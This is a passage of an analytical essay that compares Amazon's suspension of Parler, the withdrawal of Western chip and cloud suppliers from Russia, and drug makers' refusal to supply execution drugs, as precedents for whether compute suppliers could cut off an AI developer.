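Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and it did little to moderate what its users posted. It had rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) since 2018. *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler* (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021) reports that Amazon alerted Parler to more than 100 posts with violent content over seven weeks from November 2020, and that an Amazon executive told a court Parler never acted on them. Some of the posts threatened Amazon's drivers and executives.

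On 6 January 2021 a crowd trying to overturn Trump's election defeat stormed the Capitol. Parler proposed that volunteers find dangerous posts and pass them to a "jury" of users, but Amazon did not expect this to work. On 9 January Amazon announced that it would suspend Parler at the end of 10 January, and the site went offline that night. Amazon had known about the posts for weeks, so the riot probably explains the timing better than Parler's breach of Amazon's terms does.

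Amazon had much better evidence than Microsoft because Parler's posts were public and could be compared with Amazon's rules against harmful content. Parler also admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. An AI developer that rents computing power is more like Unit 8200, since its provider normally cannot see its code or data.

Parler sued Amazon on 11 January and asked the court to restore its service at once. It argued that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a competing network, and that the contract gave Parler 30 days to correct a breach. The judge refused ten days later. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains that another clause let Amazon suspend or terminate service immediately if Parler broke the agreement, which Parler did not deny having done. Parler had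 also produced no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had acted together. An Amazon executive swore that the company's policy is never to discuss one customer with another.

That policy helped Amazon in court, but it would make it difficult for suppliers to coordinate a refusal to supply an AI developer. Amazon did not need to coordinate with anyone to drop Parler. Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* reports that Parler's chief executive told the court at least six very large providers had turned the company down. Each had seen the riot on television and had a reputation to protect. When the evidence is public and the customer is unpopular, suppliers can reach the same decision without an agreement that would break antitrust law.

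For a time Parler had only a bare-bones web page, which relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021). The network returned on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off. Its new host was SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles whose chief executive said it did not condone hate but supported "the right to private judgment" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). In 2022 Parler's owners bought a cloud company with 50,000 square feet of data centre space. Parler still failed later, after competing sites had appeared, and new owners revived it on their own cloud.

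Parler took five weeks to replace Amazon as its host, but Apple was harder to replace because its App Store was the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. Apple had removed Parler from the store and readmitted it in May 2021 only after Parler had tightened its moderation on iPhones. An AI developer refused by one cloud company would probably need longer than Parler did to find another, because a small host like SkySilk would not have enough chips.

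### Chips and cloud services in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, suppliers withdrew from the whole Russian market at once, though much of this was not voluntary. On 24 February the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced chips, computers and related equipment to Russia, and planned to refuse most applications. The rules also covered many chips that TSMC and other foreign companies made with American technology. But they exempted some consumer devices and did not stop cloud companies from serving ordinary Russian businesses that were not under sanctions.

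| Company | What it stopped | Did sanctions require this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Sales from March 2022, and its Russian office in October | For advanced chips, but not for closing the office |
| Intel | All shipments in March 2022, all business operations in April | Partly |
| Amazon | New AWS accounts from Russia and Belarus, March 2022 | No |
| Google | New cloud customers, March 2022 | No |
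| Microsoft | New sales, March 2022 | Only for some customers and products |
| Oracle | All Russian operations, March 2022 | Only for some customers and products |

On 2 March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, asked Oracle on Twitter to stop doing business in Russia. Oracle replied within hours that it had already suspended all operations there. Fedorov had no power over Oracle, but Western governments, newspapers and many customers wanted the same thing, and sanctions were already making business in Russia difficult.

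The cloud companies' voluntary steps against Russia were mild. Amazon, Google and Microsoft turned away new customers but let many existing ones stay. Amazon gave up little, because it had no data centres in Russia and did not sell to the Russian government. Microsoft kept serving some existing corporate customers for two years and began to cut them off in March 2024, after a European Union ban on supplying certain business software to Russian companies required it to.

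Russia also found other ways to get chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Russia had imported more than $1 billion of advanced American and European chips in the first nine months of 2023, many of them through traders in third countries. Legal bans did not prevent these imports, and a voluntary refusal by the manufacturers would have done even less, because the traders did not buy from them openly.

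### How many Western companies left?

*Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, by Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, identified 1,404 companies from the EU and G7 countries that had subsidiaries in Russia before the invasion. By late November 2022, only 120 of them (8.5%) had sold or closed at least one subsidiary. The companies that left had employed 15.3% of the group's workers but earned only 6.5% of its profits, so leaving seems to have been easier for companies with less profit to lose.

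By contrast, a list kept by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld's team at Yale University by then included more than 1,000 companies that had curtailed their Russian business beyond what sanctions required. That total included companies that had only suspended sales or scaled back. The list graded companies from A, for leaving completely, to F, for continuing as before.

A chip maker that stopped all shipments to Russia but kept its subsidiary there would count as restrained on Yale's list and as still present in the Swiss study. The two groups also chose different companies. Yale followed public announcements, which mostly come from well-known multinationals, while Evenett and Pisani used a business database that included many little-known firms. Sonnenfeld's team objected that some of those firms were really Russian businesses registered in the West, but Evenett and Pisani stood by their results.

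Divestment is a strict test of whether a company left Russia, because it required a buyer and, before long, the Russian government's permission. It is also the wrong test of whether a supplier cut off computing power, because a supplier can keep an office in a country without selling anything there, or close the office and still serve customers from abroad.

### Drug makers and executions

For decades, nearly all American states that executed prisoners by injection used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Its only American manufacturer, Hospira, wanted to move production to Italy, where the authorities demanded a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

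States switched to pentobarbital for executions, a sedative made by the Danish company Lundbeck. Doctors also used it to treat epilepsy, so Lundbeck did not want to withdraw it. In July 2011 the company began to check every order, refuse prisons in states that carried out executions, and make other buyers sign a promise not to resell the drug. A chip maker that wanted to keep its products from one developer would also have to prevent resale, though the goods it had to track would be far more valuable.

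More than 20 companies adopted similar restrictions over the next few years. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, did the same. According to the campaign group Reprieve, every manufacturer with federal approval to make a potential execution drug had by then blocked sales for executions. Of these cases, this comes closest to a refusal by all the established suppliers of a product.

Refusing to supply drugs for executions cost the companies almost nothing, because executions used tiny amounts of drugs that hospitals bought in bulk. In December 2011 the EU also began to require export permits for drugs of this kind that could be used in executions, which gave European manufacturers a binding rule to support their own policies.

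The states responded in several ways:

- Texas and others bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product.
- Many states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names, which protected those suppliers from the publicity that had moved the large manufacturers.
- Some tried other drugs, such as the sedative midazolam. Oklahoma used it in 2014 to execute Clayton Lockett, who took 43 minutes to die.
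- Texas and Arizona ordered sodium thiopental from India in 2015, but federal officials seized it.
- Tennessee brought back the electric chair as an alternative, Utah the firing squad, and in 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but courts and juries were also turning against the death penalty, so the drug shortage explains only part of the decline. Some states were unable to carry out executions for years. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, and resumed after passing a secrecy law. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018, and its governor has said he fears that drug companies would stop selling the state medicines for other patients. The national total rose above 40 again in 2025.

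Computing power would be harder to replace in this way. A typical execution with pentobarbital needs about five grams, which one small pharmacy can make in secret, whereas no small manufacturer can produce the chips for a frontier training run. But a government may instead change its execution method, as Alabama did, and an AI developer might similarly look for ways to train a model with fewer chips.

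### What prompted suppliers to act

| Case | Immediate trigger | Source of the evidence | Cost to the supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | A press investigation, then protests | Leaks, later Microsoft's business records | Small |
| Amazon and Parler | The Capitol riot | Public posts, Parler's own admissions | Small |
| Suppliers to Russia | The invasion and sanctions | Public events | Small for most, large for a few |
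| Execution drugs | Campaigns, an Italian demand, EU export rules | Public records of executions | Very small |

In all four cases, people could point to a harm that had already happened or was ongoing. Microsoft and Amazon could also point to a rule the customer had accepted, which let them present their decisions as enforcing a contract rather than making a political choice. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, doubts that Amazon treats all customers equally and suggests that current events and public relations influenced its decision. They probably influenced the other decisions too.

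A supplier would find it harder to cut off a developer because an unfinished AI model seemed dangerous. The harm would not yet have happened, experts might disagree about how likely it was, and the developer would hold the best evidence. Microsoft's terms already require customers to keep AI systems under human oversight, but a developer could comply and still train a model that Microsoft considered too dangerous. Huang's answer that he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer therefore goes beyond anything these companies did, since he would have to act before the kind of public disaster that prompted Amazon to act.
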